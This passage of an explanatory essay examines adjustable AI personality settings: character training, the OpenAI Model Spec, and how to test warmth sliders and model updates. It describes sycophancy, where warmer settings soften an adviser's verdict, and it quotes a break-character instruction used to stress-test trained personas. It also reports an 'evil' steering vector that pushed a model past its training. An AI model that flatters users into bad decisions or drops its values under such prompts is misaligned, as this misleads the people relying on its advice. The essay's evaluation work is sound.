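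There is even less evidence that forewarning helps. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, yet posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August, when the model had disappeared abruptly. Warnings may still help. The February removal came after months of campaigning, and two weeks gave people time to organise, but the reaction might have been worse without notice.

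A warning can help in practical ways, whether or not it makes people feel better. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts about the shutdown of an AI agent, points out that an announcement gives users time to save information and plan a move to another service. The baker could use that time to save the reasoning behind her adviser's verdict on the lease.

Users' beliefs about the change may also matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how relationships with AI companions end. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, the researchers found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company and the model behind it. Such a user might blame the company for interfering with a companion that still exists, while another might conclude that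 the companion is gone.

I think users accept a change more easily when they have control over it, but control probably doesn't matter more than the change itself. Users care when a companion turns cold, and being able to undo the change only partly makes up for it. For small adjustments of tone, control could well matter more than the change, because users have less to object to. None of these studies covers that case.

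### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could let people use the same AI adviser for several weeks to get to know its character, then either lower its warmth by a fixed amount or leave it unchanged. A third of the participants would change the setting themselves, a third would hear about the change in advance, and a third would hear nothing. Everyone would then rate from 0 to 100 how much it still seemed like the same adviser.

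Each of the three groups needs members whose adviser doesn't change, including some who move a slider that does nothing and some who hear about an update that never happens. Otherwise the researcher couldn't tell a reaction to the change from a reaction to the slider or the announcement. In the Replika experiment, for example, merely offering people a way back increased their mourning for a companion that hadn't changed. The researcher would have to explain the deception afterwards.

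Suppose the real change lowers the rating by 30 points among people who were told nothing, by 25 among those who were warned and by 10 among those who moved the setting themselves. The warning then reduces the drop by 5 points. People who move the setting also know that a change is coming, so control reduces the drop by a further 15. The remaining 10 points are the effect of the change itself. If all three groups lost about 30 points, the rating would depend on the character staying constant, and warning and control would make little difference.

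People who choose a cooler adviser presumably want one, which could make the effect of control look larger than it is. To address this, the researcher could ask everyone at the start whether they would prefer more or less warmth, and enrol only those who want less. All three groups would then get a change they liked, but only some participants would make it themselves. A second version could enrol people who liked the warmth and tell some of them to lower it, which would test whether making an unwelcome change oneself helps.

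The researcher should ask participants to rate how similar the adviser seems and to predict how it will answer a new question, such as whether the baker should buy a second oven. Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because people can notice a new manner and still know what to expect. If their predictions matched its answers as often after the change as before it, the adviser would have remained predictable, even to people who said it felt different.

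Researchers also need to test trust through behaviour. They could have the adviser give some recommendations known to be good and others known to be bad, then count how often people followed each kind before and after the change. If cooler replies led people to reject more of the bad advice and keep following the good, their trust would have become more accurate, even if they reported less trust on a questionnaire.

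## Which traits training should fix and which should stay adjustable

An adjustable adviser would be easier to trust if users could not change some of its traits. Companies can fix those traits through character training, which changes the model's weights and so affects every conversation, whatever the baker selects in the warmth menu. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this work as essential at the leading AI companies but not well established in academic research. Lambert also helped develop the first open version of the method, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues describe in *Open Character Training* (2025).

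### From a list of statements to a character

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to have each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately harmful ones. They first wrote a constitution for each character, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

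Next came distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation then taught it to favour the in-character answer, c, over its own plain answer, r, by reducing

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r)) ] )

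Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the probabilities affect the loss. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the in-character answer and halves that of the plain one, the loss falls to 0.63. The researchers added two smaller terms, one to keep the model from changing too much and one to make the in-character answers more likely in absolute terms.

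The formula rewards whatever distinguishes the two answers. If GLM 4.5 Air also writes longer answers or makes different mistakes, the model learns some of that too. Steering vectors have the same weakness.

In the last stage, called introspection, the model generated its own training text. It produced 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about itself and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. When prompted for a Wikipedia-style biography, the "nonchalant" Llama described its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers trained the model on these 12,000 texts to fill in details of the character that ten statements leave out.

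To see what else had changed, the researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge inferred the choice from the reply, and the researchers used 25,000 of these choices to rank the traits. The loving constitution moved arrogance down the ranking as well as moving gentle traits up. It also made the three models' rankings more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

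So character training changes other traits too. Maiya and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. But it might be a drawback for a developer who wants to fix one trait and let users adjust related ones.

### Trained characters under pressure

To compare trained characters with prompted and steered ones, the researchers gave all of them 500 ordinary prompts, each with an added instruction to break character. One such instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from.

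Prompted characters often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered characters held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. On average, the classifier recognised the trained characters most reliably.

This is good evidence that training changes a model's default character. It is weaker evidence that the character resists pressure, because a model trained to be sarcastic is arguably obeying when it stays sarcastic after being told to be its real self. The baker would be more likely to write "please be serious for a minute". The study doesn't report how trained characters respond to a plain request for less of a trait, so a developer can't tell from it whether a warmth menu would still work on them.

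In another test, which resembles a change of setting mid-conversation, the original model gave the first answer and a trained version continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the introspection stage, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, because the models more often returned to the style of the first answer. A trained character can therefore overcome one reply in a different style, though twenty might be harder to overcome.

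The researchers also had a judge choose the more coherent of two answers. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained character.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation without introspection | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

These wins are probably overstated. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the answers the trained models learned from, so it may have scored text like its own higher. The steering also looks too strong. In the printed example, steered Llama discusses vaccines in a long run of hyphenated capitals, which happens when a vector exceeds its working range. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based scoring may be biased or circular and recommend adding human raters.

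They also report that only the harmful character lost ability, but their figures for Qwen suggest otherwise. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training in the loving character. Something in the training procedure is a more likely cause than the warmth effect Ibrahim and colleagues found, because the score also fell to 47.9% for the "flourishing" character, whose description includes telling hard truths. Gemma's score rose from 43.9% to 46.6% after training in the loving character. These scores don't show how the loving models would treat a sad user with a false belief, because the test consists of plain questions.

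### What developers want to keep constant

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude calls for a stable identity with an adaptable tone. Claude can change its voice or adopt a persona when a user or business asks, but its underlying values should stay the same.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out what users and developers can adjust by giving each rule a level of authority. They can't override rules at the highest levels, root and system, but they can override many of the others by asking explicitly. An implicit request is enough to override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, a user who asks the model to play a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

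OpenAI adds that customisation of ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override anything above guideline level. This sets a definite boundary between fixed and adjustable traits, at least in the written policy. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to respect the same boundary but doesn't require it, so the baker would have less protection if her bank provided her adviser.

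In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it retired most of the detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

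This gives the bakery test an official standard. A user who turns warmth up is asking for a kinder tone, not a favourable view of her lease. If setting warmth to "More" makes ChatGPT more likely to recommend signing, the model is breaking OpenAI's rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

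In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions in detail and finds the top-level commitments unchanged, so the limit on customisation presumably survives. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the two companies may have moved further apart.

### Three ways to divide the character

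Both companies favour some version of a fixed core with an adjustable manner. The best argument for it is that what people know about an adviser still applies when its settings change. If the baker has learned that the adviser is careful about fixed costs, she can still count on that after she asks it to be blunter. A fixed core also protects people when someone else changes the settings. If a bank made its adviser more cheerful, the baker would feel differently about the conversation, which is bad in itself, but she would still get the same advice.

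Others would let users set most of the character, because no core is neutral. Somebody at an AI company decided how cautious an adviser should be, and the baker may reasonably be bolder than that person. Companies have also used their control badly, as Replika's users found when their companions turned cold overnight. Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec also support this view. OpenAI calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and makes as many rules as possible into guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In the new version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs.

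But users can only choose effects they know about. The baker can tell that a reply is warm, but not that it is more likely to be wrong about her tax. If she knew enough to catch the mistake, she wouldn't have needed to ask. User choice works better in fiction, where a novelist who wants a bitter narrator can read the result and judge it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* supports using trait vectors to diagnose a model's character more than to control it. Steering mainly brings out behaviour that training has discouraged. The researchers advise against using these vectors directly in therapy, education, law or medicine without expert review and further testing.

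The most useful example is the "evil" vector, which had to be taken from a more compliant version of gpt-oss-20b because the original refused to play the part. When this vector was added to the original model, its average evil score peaked at 61.6 out of 100. Scores varied widely, and in some replies the model noted in its written reasoning that it was heading towards harm and changed course. A developer who had tested only prompts would have thought that training had fixed this trait in place, but anyone able to edit the model's activations could still change it.

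Diagnosis doesn't make the baker's adviser less gushing, so it can't fully replace controls. But it works well with a fixed core, because a developer needs a way to check that the core hasn't changed.

### Where manner becomes substance

A fixed core with an adjustable manner works only if developers can tell the two apart. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes manner more than content, and give the example of several Llama characters asked where to buy steroids. All of them decline, but their replies contain different information. The original model offers nothing beyond the refusal. The sarcastic reply mentions legal supplements that need no prescription, the casual one recommends talking to a health professional, and the protective one acknowledges that steroids have legitimate medical uses. Someone with a medical reason for asking would learn much more from the protective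 reply than from the original.

The same problem arises in the new Model Spec. Earlier versions included instructions to love humanity and be curious. These ranked above guideline level, so in principle personalisation in ChatGPT could not override them. OpenAI removed them along with other style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." He has a point, since a model that cares about people may notice risks that a merely polite one ignores. OpenAI could reply that "care" is now one of the five values and includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

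Arguing over the names of traits won't settle this. A developer could instead classify each setting by what it does to the answers. Take a set of questions that call for a recommendation or a fact. For each question q, let p₀(q) be the share of replies that give a particular verdict at the default setting, and p_s(q) the share that give it at setting s. The setting changes only manner, as far as the test can show, if

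|p_s(q) − p₀(q)| ≤ δ for every question q

where δ is the largest difference the developer will accept. Suppose δ is 5 percentage points, and the default adviser recommends against the lease in 80% of replies. If "Less" warmth gives 82% and "More" gives 61%, then "Less" passes and "More" fails. The developer could weaken "More" until it passed, or train the model to give warm replies without softening its verdict.

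The test needs many replies. With 2,000 at each setting, the margin of error from chance alone is about 2.5 points either way, which is tolerable for a limit of 5 points. The test should also count omissions, such as when a warm reply never mentions the rent. Because it compares each setting only with the default, every setting could pass and still be too flattering if the default adviser already is.

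By this standard, emoji and formality should be safe to leave to users, and so should humour over much of its range. Warmth and assertiveness would probably be safe to adjust only within limits, since strong warmth can become agreement and strong assertiveness can become overconfidence. Controls for sycophancy, like the subservience slider in the study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, fail the standard entirely because they directly adjust how readily the model agrees. Honesty, readiness to disagree and caution about serious harm should be fixed in training. Offering "more honest" as a setting would imply that the other settings are less honest.

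### Testing 390,625 configurations

Sliders that each pass when tested alone may still fail in combination. The eight five-position sliders in the study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues allow 390,625 configurations. Testing every configuration on a single question about a lease, with 2,000 replies each, would require about 781 million replies.

Testing two sliders at a time requires far fewer replies. There are 28 ways to choose two sliders from eight, and each pair has 25 combinations of positions, for a total of 700. If the other six sliders stay at their defaults, only 481 of these are distinct, because some configurations appear under more than one pair (the all-default configuration appears under all 28). Testing those 481 would require just under a million replies per question.

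Testing sliders in pairs misses any problem that takes three sliders to produce. High warmth, high humour and low assertiveness might together lead the adviser to joke about the rent and move on, although no two of those settings would. Testing every configuration with exactly three sliders away from their defaults would add 3,584 tests and could still miss problems that need four.

Random sampling helps with this. If a developer picks 300 of the 390,625 configurations at random and all of them pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the total would fail. But 1% is still about 3,900 configurations, and users don't choose at random, so a few bad configurations could be among the most popular. Sampling partly according to what users select would therefore be sensible.

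The other option is to offer fewer configurations. If each slider starts in the middle and users can move the sliders by no more than three steps in total, only 817 configurations remain, few enough to test them all. Users could still make one trait much stronger and another slightly weaker, or change three traits slightly, though some would find the limit annoying. A shared limit also suits steering vectors, since the safe strength for each trait shrinks as more traits become active.

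ChatGPT's controls already offer a limited number of options, so OpenAI could test all 567 combinations of menu settings and base personalities. Custom instructions and memories undo much of this advantage, because users can write anything in them and no finite set of tests can cover everything they might write.

### When the model changes under the settings

A test result applies to one version of a model, and versions change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company rewrote the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. Users could still adjust warmth, but "More" and "Less" are relative to the default, which had changed. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so the baker could have returned to an old conversation and received replies from a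 different model without having changed her settings.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering on the free and cheapest plans. On the Plus and Pro plans, the change affected only the model that takes over when a user reaches the message limit, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. A Plus or Pro user could therefore reach the limit halfway through a discussion of a lease and get less flattering answers for the rest of it.

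A mistake can also change what a label means. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on its "Extended" setting, and restored it 25 days later, on 4 February. Thinking time isn't a trait, but a warmth setting could go wrong in the same way, and users would have more trouble noticing.

Developers should therefore rerun their tests, and recalibrate any steering vectors, whenever the model or its system prompt changes. A full sweep of strengths and layers in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* took up to about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor, or roughly 100 hours for eight traits. The researchers also tried a shortcut, scoring unsteered answers to 20 to 40 prompts and using the scores to predict whether a trait is natural or steerable. The predictions matched the full sweep for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.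 The shortcut would do as a first check after an update, though it doesn't measure side effects.

OpenAI monitors models after release. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week because automated tools had detected more flagged content. Such monitoring can catch a rise in harmful text, but probably not a warmth setting that has become slightly too agreeable. The announcements of the January and March changes mention no test of whether the Warmth menu still worked as before. Businesses can limit the problem by choosing a stable model. OpenAI tells developers that the model behind its "chat-latest" option will change regularly and recommends the GPT-6 family for finished products.

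Logging would make failures easier to trace. For every reply, the software could record the model version, the position of each control, who last moved it and when. If the baker later complained that her adviser had talked her into the lease, the business could rerun her question with the same settings and see how often it got the same advice. Release notes date changes for everyone, so they can't show which settings applied to her conversation. OpenAI's notes don't describe a log of trait settings that users can consult.

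OpenAI has gone further on telling users about adjustments. In the 2025 Spec, it promises to be transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for instance through system messages. ChatGPT users can see their own menu settings and, according to the release notes, ChatGPT will tell them which model is active if they ask. Personalisation from memory is harder to see. In Mowshowitz's summary of the new guidance on context, the model should where possible work what it knows about a user into its replies silently or naturally. This makes conversation more pleasant, but it also lets the model adjust its own manner without anyone changing a setting.

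Outside ChatGPT, the baker may see none of this. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's instructions, and that developers may not know about OpenAI's system messages. A business could at least display the settings it controls, such as "Warmth: low, set by your bank on 3 May", but it couldn't promise that the list was complete.
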